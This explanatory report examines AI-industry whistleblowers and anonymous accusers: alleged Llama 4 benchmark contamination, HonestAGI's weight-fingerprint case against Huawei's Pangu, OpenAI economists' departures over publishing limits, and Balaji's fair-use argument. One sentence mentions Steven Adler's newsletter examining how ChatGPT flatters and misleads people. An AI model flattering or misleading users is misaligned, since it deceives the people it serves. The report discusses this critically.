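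The FTC confirmed that it had received Jones's letter and declined to comment further. Microsoft left Copilot Designer on the market but started blocking some requests, and AIWI reports that prompts like those Jones had described no longer produced the same images. The timing suggests that the publicity helped, although the Taylor Swift images had also put Microsoft under pressure. Jones kept his job. OpenAI, which had not answered his first report, later met him to discuss his concerns and publicly thanked him for finding a different flaw.

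## Anonymous posts about Meta's Llama 4 and Huawei's Pangu

Shane Jones and the DeepMind researchers signed their posts, so readers knew where they worked and could judge what they were likely to know. In 2025, two serious accusations against AI companies came from writers whom nobody has publicly identified. In April, someone claiming to work at Meta wrote that its leaders had suggested training Llama 4, the company's new family of language models, on the questions used to test it. In July, a group calling itself HonestAGI published calculations suggesting that Huawei had built a model from one that Alibaba had released. Specialists easily recognized who was behind the joke name on "Stochastic Parrots", but readers learned nothing from the names HonestAGI gave, and the Llama 4 writer didn't give a name.

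### The Llama 4 post

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. According to VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*, an unverified post about Llama 4 appeared on 1point3acres, a Chinese-language forum in North America, and then spread to Reddit. The writer claimed to be a researcher in Meta's generative AI group, and alleged that the model had done badly in internal tests and that leaders had "suggested blending test sets from various benchmarks" into the later stages of training to make the scores presentable. The writer also claimed to have resigned over this and to have asked Meta to leave their name off the technical report.

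Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president of generative AI, denied on X that the company had trained on test sets. "That's simply not true and we would never do that," he wrote, as quoted in *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, a copy of a story from The Verge. Meta blamed bugs for the uneven quality users had noticed.

The anonymous writer described a suggestion from Meta's leaders, and Al-Dahle denied that the company had acted on any such idea. Both could be telling the truth if staff had refused to carry it out.

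### Leaked answers and a tuned entry

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that developers use to compare models. It works only if the models have not seen the questions. If the questions get into a model's training data, the model can memorise the answers, which is called benchmark contamination. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions without having seen them. If it memorises the answers to a random 30, it will get those right and about 42 of the other 70, for a score of about 72. Contamination often happens by accident, because people post test questions on the web and developers collect web text, but the anonymous writer alleged that there was a proposal to do it on purpose.

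Meta had meanwhile entered an experimental version of Maverick in a public ranking called LMArena. Visitors to LMArena put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. There is no answer key to leak, but a company can still tune a model to write in a style that voters like. Meta had tuned its entry in this way, and it took second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta released a different version to the public, who could not download the one that had been ranked. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, told The Verge that the ranking had impressed him and that he was kicking himself "for not reading the small print".

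LMArena responded that Meta had not interpreted its policy the way LMArena expected, and should have made clearer that the entry was a version customised for human preference. This confirms the complaint about the tuned entry but has no bearing on whether Meta trained any model on test questions.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, went further when he left the company. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him telling the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. If so, the problem extended beyond LMArena, and perhaps no single model had earned all the scores Meta published. LeCun was leaving on poor terms, but he made the accusation under his own name, against a company where he had worked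 for more than a decade.

The quoted remarks do not mention training on test questions. Slashdot's headline says he "confirms" benchmark manipulation, which a reader could easily take as proof that the anonymous writer was right. But he confirmed a different kind of manipulation, which the English versions of the post do not mention.

The writer's own allegation remains unresolved. Anyone who downloads Llama 4 can look for signs of contamination, for example by comparing its score on a public benchmark with its score on newly written questions of the same kind. A much lower score on the new questions would be suspicious, though they might be harder. Even good evidence of contamination would not show that it was intentional. Searching the training data would be more direct, but outsiders do not have it. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gave Meta a score of zero for identifying its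 five largest public datasets. Meta had disclosed the amount of training data, about 22 trillion tokens (small units such as word fragments) for Maverick, but had described the sources only in general terms.

### What the translations changed

Most people outside the forum read the accusation in English, and the English versions differ. The table compares the wording in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* and FastML's *Llama 4 smells bad*.

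| Detail | Neowin | FastML |
|---|---|---|
| If the team missed its deadline at the end of April | Leaders "may stop further investment" | "Dire consequences" |
| The writer's other work | "Currently also active in academia" | "Currently in academia" |
| Why Meta's vice president of AI resigned | "I've also heard" that it was for the same reason | For similar reasons, stated as a fact |

The last difference matters most. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research, had publicly announced that she was leaving, so the writer didn't need inside information to mention it. In Neowin's version, the writer passes on a rumour about her reasons, while in FastML's the writer seems to know them. FastML did warn readers that the whole post might be bait. No evidence has emerged that Pineau left because of Llama 4's test scores.

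Summaries changed the story further. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* presented the leaders' suggestion as something they had allegedly done. BestHub's *Meta AI VP Responds to Llama 4 Controversies* called the writer "a current academic", omitting the "also" that had allowed for the same person having a job at Meta. DataFunTalk's later *Llama 4 Open‑Source Release Marred by Performance Failures and Alleged Training‑Data Cheating* gave the source as "multiple internal employees". Someone who read several of these accounts might have thought that independent witnesses agreed, when most of the detail came from one post.

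### HonestAGI's fingerprint

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters, on 30 June 2025. It had trained the model on its own Ascend chips and wanted to show that they could compete with Nvidia's, which American export rules made hard to buy in China. On 4 July HonestAGI posted its accusation against Huawei, with supporting calculations, on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

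A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains many alternative sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. A developer can train one from scratch or "upcycle" a smaller, conventional model by copying its parameters (weights) into the larger design and training it further. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), the paper that accompanied the GitHub post, argued that Huawei had upcycled Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

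The HonestAGI group looked for traces of Qwen in the attention weights, which govern how a model relates each token to the others. Every layer has four tables of these weights, called query, key, value and output. The group calculated each table's standard deviation, which measures how widely its numbers spread around their average. For each kind of table, this gave a sequence σ₁, σ₂, … σ_L, where L is the number of layers. They rescaled each sequence by subtracting its mean and dividing by its own standard deviation, then measured the correlation between the two models' sequences. A correlation of 1 means that the sequences rise and fall together in exact proportion. When the models had different numbers of layers, the group stretched the shorter sequence by filling in values between its points.

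Suppose a four-layer model has spreads of 0.020, 0.024, 0.022 and 0.030. A copy with every weight doubled would have spreads of 0.040, 0.048, 0.044 and 0.060. After rescaling, the two sequences are identical, so their correlation is 1 and the doubling does not hide the copying.

The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867 for the query tables, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, averaging 0.927. The group compared 12 models from Alibaba's Qwen series, Meta's Llama series and a few others. Most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. Pangu therefore resembled Qwen2.5-14B more closely than Alibaba's own models generally resembled one another.

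Yoon and colleagues also tried the method on models with known ancestry. The pattern persisted after Nvidia fine-tuned a Llama model and after other developers trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason. It remained clearly recognisable in Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba had openly upcycled from a model with 1.8 billion parameters. Qwen1.5-MoE is the most relevant comparison for Pangu, but it is only one model.

### How far the number can be trusted

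A high correlation can arise without copying. In the four-layer example, an unrelated model whose spreads rise in equal steps (0.010, 0.012, 0.014 and 0.016) would have a correlation of about 0.84 with the first model, because both sequences go up. Real models have dozens of layers, but the problem remains if training tends to produce similar trends. The group had not set a cut-off for a match in advance, and its comparison models came mostly from two families.

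HonestAGI conceded part of this. According to a copy of its GitHub page in sweetsky123's *LLM-Fingerprint*, it acknowledged that some models overlap in their value and output tables, the two that gave Pangu its highest scores, and that one or two such matches could be coincidence. It responded with more measurements, including one of bias terms, which are constants added after the query, key and value calculations. Alibaba used them in Qwen models up to version 2.5, while most other open models, including Qwen3, had dropped them. Pangu had them too, with a similar spike in the early layers. Huawei could have borrowed the design without the weights, but that would not explain why the values followed the same pattern.

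Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested the formula on a much larger set of 149 models and variants descended from seven base models. With a cut-off that would falsely flag 1% of unrelated pairs, the formula identified 99.2% of related pairs. This result answers much of the worry about chance resemblance. Some doubt remains for Pangu because the set included fine-tuned, compressed and merged models but no upcycled ones.

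*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) provides the best support, using a different measurement. It compares embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent tokens. A developer could rotate all of a model's embeddings together, adjust the other weights to match, and leave its answers unchanged. Models that start from different random numbers therefore end up with embeddings oriented in unrelated directions, while further training barely rotates a model's embeddings.

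Their method finds the rotation that best lines up the embeddings of tokens that two models share. It then finds the reordering of the embedding columns that comes closest to this rotation, and scores the agreement as T. If each embedding has n numbers, a perfect match gives T = n. The probability that two unrelated models would score T or higher is at most about n! × e^(−T²/2), where n! accounts for every reordering the method could have chosen.

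Pangu and Qwen divide text into different tokens, which makes one of the researchers' tests especially useful. They took a small Qwen model with n = 896, discarded its embeddings, and trained new ones for a different set of tokens. After about 12 billion tokens of training, T had reached 326 and the probability was around 1 in 10^20,806. The inherited structure in the rest of the model had realigned the new embeddings.

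This probability is the chance of such a match between models that began from unrelated random numbers, not the chance that Huawei is innocent. Two models that began from the same random numbers would also match, even if nobody had copied a trained model. When Zhang and Goldstein trained models on the same data from different random numbers, the method showed no significant relationship, so similar training data would not explain a match. The method cannot show which model came first, but Alibaba had published Qwen2.5 in 2024.

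In an August 2025 version of this work, Ruichong Zhang of Tsinghua University concluded that Pangu Pro MoE reuses weights from Qwen2.5-14B. The more guarded February 2026 version lists Pangu among "models of unclear origin" and states that the method is not designed to make direct accusations. Even so, a named researcher using a different technique had reached HonestAGI's central conclusion, which makes inherited weights by far the most likely explanation for the match.

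### Huawei's reply

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that the laboratory said it had developed the model itself and trained it from scratch on Ascend chips, not by continuing to train another company's model. It added that some of its code followed common open-source practice and carried the proper licences and notices. The company also pointed to its new architecture, according to an Efficient Ops article comparing the two models. Huawei's technical report on the model, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), describes how this architecture groups the experts so that work spreads more evenly across chips.

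Most of this is compatible with HonestAGI's claim. A developer can put copied weights into a new architecture and train them further on Ascend chips, and notices about code don't show where the weights came from. Only the statement that Huawei trained the model from scratch contradicts the analysis. Huawei could support that statement by releasing copies of the model saved during the first days of training. If the statement is true, those copies should look nearly random.

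Yoon and colleagues went well beyond their evidence when they accused Huawei of fabricating its technical report and wrote that the model's main contributors were "probably aware of their misconduct". A model's weights cannot show what anybody knew or intended. Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B for others to download and adapt, so using it would not in itself be theft. Failing to credit it and telling the public that Huawei's model was new would be more serious.

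### People who said they were insiders

Within days of the analysis, someone who claimed to work on Huawei's Pangu team posted a long essay on GitHub accusing colleagues of passing off other companies' models as their own. If the writer did work there, the essay is testimony about how the team behaved, which HonestAGI's analysis could not provide. But HonestAGI had already published its figures, so an outsider could have taken the link between Pangu and Qwen from them. The essay's agreement with the figures therefore neither confirms them independently nor establishes that the writer worked for Huawei.

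HonestAGI's GitHub page described messages from several people claiming to belong to the Pangu team, who said that another model, Pangu Ultra MoE, was very similar to DeepSeek-V3, a model from a different Chinese company. The group said it could not verify this because Huawei had not released that model and the group did not know who had sent the messages. Users on the page also claimed that developers had changed Pangu's vocabulary, the set of tokens it recognises. Anyone can check that the two vocabularies differ, but the files don't show whether Huawei changed Pangu's vocabulary to hide copying or for an ordinary technical reason.

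### Checking a claim without knowing its author

A reader who distrusts HonestAGI can repeat its main calculation without relying on the group. The reader should get the model files from Huawei and Alibaba, because HonestAGI might have altered its copies. The formula needs only a standard function for calculating spread. Shao's team ran it on four models in the Qwen2.5-7B lineage in less than 50 seconds using two consumer graphics cards, though Pangu is much larger. The reader should choose a cut-off and comparison models, including both upcycled and unrelated ones, before looking at the result.

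None of this would help verify the Llama 4 post. Confirming the claim about what leaders suggested would require a second witness, a message or a record of the meeting. A journalist could privately confirm the writer's job and publish the finding without the name, but no such confirmation has appeared. The claim about the technical report can't be used to test whether the writer worked on the model, because the name of anyone who didn't work on it would also be missing.

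HonestAGI's identity is also unconfirmed. The paper lists six authors, with no institutions and only one Outlook address, but a TMTPost article by zhangxinyue (2025) describes one unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

### Deletion and copies

HonestAGI's original GitHub page soon disappeared, and it is not clear who removed it or why. The page remained available on the Wayback Machine, and the paper circulated separately as a preprint. Another account, sweetsky123, posted a copy of the page with a note that the original had "inexplicably disappeared".

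Unlike the paper, the copy opens with an emoji-filled summary that announces a "bombshell discovery" and promises "legal evidence" for enforcing copyright, though further down it is more careful about ruling out coincidence. The text refers to "the researchers" in some places and "our paper" in others, so readers cannot tell whether one of the original authors posted it. It cites numbered discussion threads on the deleted page for some of the extra results and the supposed insiders' claims. The owner archived the copy on 31 July 2025, making it read-only, so nobody can add objections or corrections there.

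## OpenAI researchers who left in order to publish: economics and policy

Anyone can check the names and former jobs of Miles Brundage and Tom Cunningham, unlike those of the anonymous writers who accused Meta and Huawei. Brundage, a policy researcher, left OpenAI in October 2024, partly because its limits on publishing had become too tight for him. Cunningham, an economist, left in September 2025 and told colleagues in a farewell message that his team was under pressure to advocate for the company. He has published a good deal since, but none of it appears to be the research that OpenAI was reportedly reluctant to release.

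### Brundage's reasons

Brundage had spent more than six years at OpenAI, where he ran policy research and then advised executives and the board on "AGI readiness", meaning readiness to build, release and govern increasingly capable AI safely. *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* gives three reasons for his departure. He found it hard to publish on every subject he cared about because OpenAI had become so prominent and people reviewed its output from so many angles. He also wanted to be less biased, and thought people were right to question policy ideas from a company with money at stake. And he had already told OpenAI's leaders much of what he thought they needed to do. He found it hard to say which reason mattered most.

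He did not accuse OpenAI of suppressing a particular paper. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of the company's policy. When journalists returned to his departure a year later, they left out much of this. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* gives the publishing constraints as his reason for leaving and omits his other reasons and his partial defence of review.

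The problem Brundage described can affect even a paper with no unflattering findings. If officials and journalists treat anything an OpenAI employee publishes as the company's position, OpenAI has a reason to check even an employee's personal opinion on regulation. Brundage was especially likely to face this problem because he wrote about how governments should regulate companies like his employer.

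He could still criticise the company while he worked there. In the same post, published before his last day, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

Brundage expected to lose some information about the newest systems but thought public sources were enough to show that policymakers should act quickly. He also expected people to take his warnings more seriously once he left, because they often dismissed such claims from industry as hype. That may be a good trade for someone who mainly argues about policy. But he left at least one project unfinished, his team's work on a way to describe levels of AI capability. He hoped that he and OpenAI could publish a paper about it, so its release still depended partly on the company.

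He planned to start or join a nonprofit. He wanted to study, among other questions, how a company could prove that its systems were safe without giving away valuable or dangerous secrets. He compared this to arms control, where countries need to show that they are keeping an agreement without revealing sensitive information.

### The economists' new managers

Brundage's departure also affected OpenAI's economists. OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team, Fortune (2024) reported. The economic research team, led by Pamela Mishkin, had been part of AGI Readiness until shortly before, and now moved under Aaron Chatterji, OpenAI's first chief economist. Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who made his name handling damaging stories for Bill Clinton. This created a conflict of interest, because Lehane now oversaw economists whose findings might embarrass OpenAI,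 but it does not prove that anyone blocked a paper.

In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become more "guarded" about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy. Four unnamed sources told Wired that at least two members of the economic research team had quit in frustration, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. An economist who had worked with OpenAI, also unnamed, told Wired that the company was increasingly publishing work that glorified its own technology.

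Two internal messages provide firmer evidence because reporters could quote from them. One is Cunningham's farewell. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports, citing Wired's sources, that he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. Other outlets made the claim stronger. Landymore paraphrased him as saying that the team was turning away from real research and acting as a propaganda arm. CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) attributes the propaganda claim to more than one researcher. The tension Cunningham described suggests that the team was presumably still doing some research, so a reader who saw only the later versions would think he had gone further than he did.

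His message is good evidence of how a member of the team saw its work but much weaker evidence about particular papers, since neither Landymore nor Gizmodo names a study that OpenAI refused to release. Gizmodo suggests data on jobs that AI might replace as an example of a negative finding but gives no numbers. "Guarded" could mean anything from refusing to release finished papers to discouraging people from starting them.

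Chatterji led a report, published in September 2025, on how people around the world used ChatGPT. OpenAI presented the report as proof that the product created economic value by raising productivity. Cunningham co-wrote it and still lists it on his résumé, so he evidently did not think everything the team produced was worthless. He may have objected to how the company presented such work, or to what it left unpublished.

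### Kwon's memo

The other internal message came from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who posted it on Slack shortly after Cunningham left. Kwon wrote that his view of "hard subjects" was "not that we shouldn't talk about them". But he argued that OpenAI was both a research institution and the leading company putting AI into the world, and that people expected it to take responsibility for the results. He said it should therefore "build solutions" as well as publish research on problems.

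This is a reasonable argument for doing more than publishing, since a company that learns its product is putting people out of work should also act on what it finds. It would be a poor argument for holding a paper back, because governments control many of the likely remedies, such as unemployment benefits and taxes, and they need the evidence whether or not OpenAI has built anything. In the passages Landymore quotes, Kwon did not say that a finding must wait for a solution. But an economist with an unwelcome result could easily have read the memo that way, and might then have chosen a different project.

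OpenAI told Wired that it had only expanded the economic research team's scope. That could be true even if the sources were right, since a team can study more subjects while releasing fewer unfavourable results. The company had also been promoting a particular view of AI's economic effects. OpenAI's *AI Economics* describes an event in Washington meant to help people understand AI as "an inherently productivity-driving innovation". The organisers were entitled to argue for that view, but a researcher with contrary evidence would have been inconvenient for them.

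OpenAI does bring in outside economists through its Economist in Residence programme, in which academics such as Annie Liang of Northwestern University join the team part-time to lead their own work. It also supports outside research. Closer access could let these economists study questions they could not answer from a university. Whether that access helps critical research depends on who approves their papers. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi also had a university post, but his link to Google was still enough to delay a paper.

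### Measuring productivity from outside

Cunningham went to METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. METR runs on donations, but OpenAI and other AI companies have given it free access to their models. He is freer to publish there than he was at OpenAI, although METR still needs some cooperation from the companies it studies.

Cunningham began with a theoretical essay on his own site, *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (2026). It distinguished models that mainly pass on what people already know from models that discover new things because their developers trained them against the real world. He expected this difference to change how companies sell access to their models, since people want new knowledge for different reasons than they want existing knowledge.

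In May he turned to how much AI raises a worker's productivity, a question closer to his old job. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) showed that the answer depends on which tasks are counted, because people change what they do once AI makes some tasks faster.

Suppose a programmer spends four hours a day coding and four writing documentation, and AI doubles the speed of coding only. The same work now takes six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 8/6, or about 1.33 times. But the programmer will probably shift towards coding. If the new day has six hours of coding and two of documentation, that work would have taken 14 hours without AI, a speedup of 14/8, or 1.75 times.

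The programmer could have kept the old mix of work and done a third more of everything, so the new day's work should be worth at least 1.33 times as much as the old. It should be worth at most 1.75 times as much, because someone with 14 hours and no AI could have done all of it, or something better. Both limits assume that doing a third more of everything is worth a third more. The philosopher Toby Ord criticised the authors' assumptions about value, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, a newsletter on the economics of AI. The authors agreed that they had simplified but said that the main result held under broader assumptions.

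The gap is widest for what they call "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them easy. Parker Whitfill, Cunningham's coauthor, used coding agents to build personal apps far faster than he could have alone. He had not thought the apps worth the effort before, so the speedup produced little value.

They applied this to a published estimate, by Tamkin and McCrory, that AI raises productivity by 17%. That estimate should be too low because it gave each task the weight it had before AI. But it also relied on people's requests to Claude, and people tend to ask for help with the parts of a job where AI helps most. A fivefold speedup on those parts overstates the speedup on the whole job. Cunningham and Whitfill suspected that the second error was larger, making 17% too high. The Windfall Trust was not convinced, because people often give a chatbot an entire translation or piece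 of writing, and the task categories in the estimate were already narrow.

Gizmodo reports that Chatterji's team at OpenAI found AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. If some of those minutes come from tasks the worker would otherwise have skipped, the gain in value is smaller than the time saved suggests. Cunningham and Whitfill's method explains why this matters, but calculating how much it affects OpenAI's figure would require the company's data.

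### Whether AI can speed up its own development

Since leaving, Cunningham has mainly studied whether AI could accelerate AI research so strongly that progress keeps speeding up by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines this as acceleration that continues even if the supply of human researchers and computing power stops growing. Cunningham and Althoff's coauthors work at METR and several universities.

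In their model, researchers improve algorithmic efficiency, meaning they find ways to train a given AI system with less computing power. The savings make the next AI systems more capable, and those systems help researchers find further improvements. But each improvement may make the next one harder to find, so this loop can fade out even if AI does much of the research.

The authors estimated whether the loop is strong enough using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. On existing estimates, making training about 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by 6.5 points. They assumed that efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year, so effort has to grow as fast as efficiency to keep progress at the same pace. The acceleration therefore sustains itself only if each extra point on the index makes AI research about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5)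 more productive.

The authors used reports of how much AI helps engineers to estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents arrived. At that rate, the 6.5-point improvement multiplies research effort by about 1.8 instead of 2.7. They concluded that self-sustaining acceleration had probably not begun, but that the effect was getting stronger and might soon cross the threshold.

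This conclusion is fragile. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) also cite an estimate that the efficiency of the whole training process improves tenfold a year, not threefold. With research effort still tripling, the same formula gives a break-even point of about 7%, which 9% would exceed. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the break-even point again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

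AI companies could settle much of this by releasing internal figures. Cunningham and colleagues published a list of the figures they would like, including how fast efficiency is improving inside the companies' laboratories and how the companies divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI models. They found no data on the share that goes on running AI models. They also suggested a cheap survey asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both. Cunningham may have seen some of these figures at OpenAI, but he is unlikely to be free to share them.

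In the model, AI research can also speed up while the wider economy barely changes, because the skills that improve algorithms may not be the ones most businesses need. The authors cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect from AI on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. A company selling AI might find that result as unwelcome as a forecast of job losses.

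### Counting discoveries

In METR's *Q* (August 2026), Cunningham and Nate Rush took a more direct approach. They gathered years of public records of discoveries and looked for a change in pace around January 2026.

Security flaws showed the sharpest change. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026. Researchers working with AI had found at least 18 of the 39. For cURL, a tool for transferring data, disclosures rose from nine in 2025 to 36 by late June, but 22 of the 36 were low severity. Lists of flaws that attackers had used grew much more slowly, although attacks can come months or years after a flaw becomes public.

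Mathematics had also sped up, but this was harder to measure. Monthly submissions in combinatorics to arXiv, the main site for preprints, roughly doubled from 377 in January to 743 in July, though this count doesn't measure the papers' value. By contrast, the authors saw no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to make software more efficient. The chess program Stockfish, for example, had gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a change.

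Cunningham and Rush found this puzzling, since AI companies had announced many such improvements to their own systems. One possible explanation was that the companies were finding more and keeping the results secret. Cunningham and Rush also warned that AI agents had collected and analysed the data and that mistakes probably remained. The source material is public, so anyone can check it.

### The data left at OpenAI

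None of this later work looks like withheld research released under another employer's name. The productivity paper applies theory to other people's estimates. The paper on AI research relies on published figures, and the count of discoveries uses public databases. None of them estimates how many jobs AI has eliminated. Cunningham left with his skills and his sense of which questions matter. Suchir Balaji and Steven Adler, two other former OpenAI employees, also worked from public data after they left.

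When the researchers left, OpenAI kept its records of how people use ChatGPT, along with any drafts based on them. Economists can still study hiring and wages without OpenAI's help, and Gizmodo noted that early research already pointed to harm among people starting their careers. But hiring data don't show which tasks workers have handed to ChatGPT, and nobody can repeat an internal study of that question without the company's records.

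After Google refused to publish Satrajit Chatterjee's chip-design paper, the leaked draft at least gave outsiders a claim to test. Nobody has published a draft, or even a title, of the missing work by OpenAI's economists. If OpenAI released an unfavourable study, readers could not tell whether managers had earlier held it back.

Brundage's question about how to prove safety without exposing secrets applies here too. OpenAI could let an independent economist compare the projects its team started with the papers it released, and report how often unfavourable results were published, without revealing any user's conversations.

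## Suchir Balaji and Steven Adler: former OpenAI staff working from public data

Suchir Balaji and Steven Adler published their work after leaving OpenAI, when they no longer needed its approval. There is no known record of the company formally refusing to release it. Balaji, a researcher, argued in October 2024 that copyright law did not clearly allow OpenAI to train ChatGPT on other people's writing. Adler, who had led the company's tests for dangerous capabilities, used his newsletter in 2025 to examine how ChatGPT flatters and misleads people. Unlike Tom Cunningham after his departure, both men wrote about OpenAI's main product, using only publicly available information.

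### Balaji's case against fair use

Balaji left OpenAI in August 2024 after nearly four years. Meyer (2024) reports in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Balaji had come to believe the company was breaking copyright law and that chatbots did society more harm than good. He set out the legal argument in *When does generative AI qualify for fair use?* (Balaji, 2024), which he posted on his personal site on 23 October, the day the New York Times published a story about him.

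Developers have to copy text to train a model on it. American law allows copying without the owner's permission if it counts as fair use. Courts weigh four factors in each case: the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the copied work; how much of the work the copier took; and the effect on the work's market or value. Balaji thought the market effect and the purpose usually mattered most.

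As evidence of market harm, Balaji cited a study that found traffic to Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 12% after ChatGPT's release. People also posted fewer questions, and the average age of the askers' accounts rose, which suggested that newer members were leaving or not joining. The study found no similar decline at Reddit. Balaji added that shares in Chegg, a homework-help company, dropped 40% after it reported that ChatGPT was hurting its growth.

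Balaji said he was not accusing OpenAI of training on either site, because its training data were not public. He may have known more than he wrote, since according to Bernoff, in *Suchir Balaji asks*, he had once organised training data for ChatGPT's predecessors. The essay contains none of that inside information, so readers can check its evidence but learn nothing new about what OpenAI copied.

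Balaji also counted lost licence fees as harm. OpenAI, Google and others had signed deals to train on data from Stack Overflow, Reddit, the Associated Press and News Corp, so an owner without a deal was missing out on income. This argument is partly circular, because owners can insist on a fee only if training requires their permission, and a court ruling on fair use has to decide whether it does.

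Balaji discussed the purpose of the use by citing the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against the Andy Warhol Foundation, under which a commercial use that serves much the same purpose as the original is unlikely to be fair use. A critic's review may hurt a book's sales, but it doesn't replace the book. Balaji thought people did use ChatGPT in place of its sources. His example was a programmer who asks why a computer adds 0.1 and 0.2 and gets 0.30000000000000004. ChatGPT and Stack Overflow explain this in different words, but a programmer who has read one explanation no longer needs the other.

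That is good evidence of competition but weaker evidence of infringement, because the explanation is a fact about how computers store numbers, and copyright protects only an author's expression of a fact. Balaji spent little time on the nature of the copied works, because copyright protects most text on the internet to some degree and courts tend to give this factor the least weight.

### How much of an answer comes from the training data

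Balaji accepted that ChatGPT almost never reproduces its training text, but he argued that copyright protects an author's creative choices as well as the exact words. He used information theory to estimate how much of this protected material ends up in ChatGPT's output.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a text is, in bits. A choice between two equally likely words carries one bit, a choice between four carries two, and a word certain to come next carries none. If X is the training data and Y is the model's output, the information they share is H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y) is the entropy of the output across every dataset the developer might have used, and H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains once the dataset is fixed. Balaji divided this shared information by H(X), the entropy of the training data.

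H(Y|X) is fairly easy to estimate, because it is the randomness in a trained model's answers. Nobody can measure H(Y), which would mean training the model on every possible dataset. Balaji therefore assumed that H(Y) was at least as large as H(X), which gives a minimum:

share of information taken ≥ 1 − H(Y|X) / H(X)

Suppose ordinary English carries 0.95 bits per character, a figure Balaji used in one example, and a ChatGPT answer carries 0.26. The minimum share is then 1 − 0.26/0.95, or about 73%. For an answer with 0.06 bits per character, it is about 94%. Balaji's estimates for a few sample ChatGPT answers ranged from 73% to 94%.

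These figures depend on the entropy of English, which is uncertain. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated it at roughly 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. Over that range, the minimum for the 0.26-bit answer varies from 57% to 80%.

The assumption about H(Y) is a bigger problem. If a chatbot answered "I don't know" to every question, its answers would have no entropy, so the formula would give 100% even though the answers used nothing from its training data. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on human ratings of its answers partly to stop it making things up, and this also makes the answers more predictable. Balaji acknowledged that his percentages could be too high for this reason and called the analysis "pretty rough". The percentages probably measure ChatGPT's predictability better than they measure how much its answers draw on its training data.

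Even an accurate percentage would include facts, grammar and stock phrases, which no author owns. It would also combine the work of everyone in the training data, while a copyright claim concerns particular works.

Balaji's experiment with GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that anyone can download, is easier to interpret. He trained it further on some of Shakespeare's works and gave it the prompt "First Citizen:". After one pass through the text, the model produced new but incoherent writing. After five, it mixed memorised phrases with new ones, and a search for long exact copies could miss much of that mixture. After ten, it reproduced the opening of *Coriolanus*. The experiment supports his view that copying comes in degrees, but it doesn't measure how much ChatGPT copies.

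### What lawyers made of the argument

OpenAI responded that it trained on publicly available data "in a manner protected by fair use and related principles". Its statement, as Meyer quotes it, does not mention Balaji's calculations. Meyer also pointed out that Balaji was not a lawyer and that many copyright lawyers expected the fair use defence to succeed. Balaji died the following month.

Matthew Sag, a law professor on the other side of the question, argued in *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI* (2024) that training is generally likely to be fair use, provided the model does not pass on the original expression to new audiences. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), filed in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, he dismissed "vague assertions" that models absorb the expressive value of the works they are trained on, an idea close to the one Balaji had tried to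 quantify. He also argued that companies may sign licences to get access to data or avoid a lawsuit, so the deals do not prove that a broader market for training rights exists.

Sag accepted that "indirect expressive substitution" might count as market harm in appropriate circumstances. Balaji's evidence of Stack Overflow's lost traffic could therefore be relevant, but someone would have to show that ChatGPT had replaced the contributors' expression and had not merely supplied the same facts.

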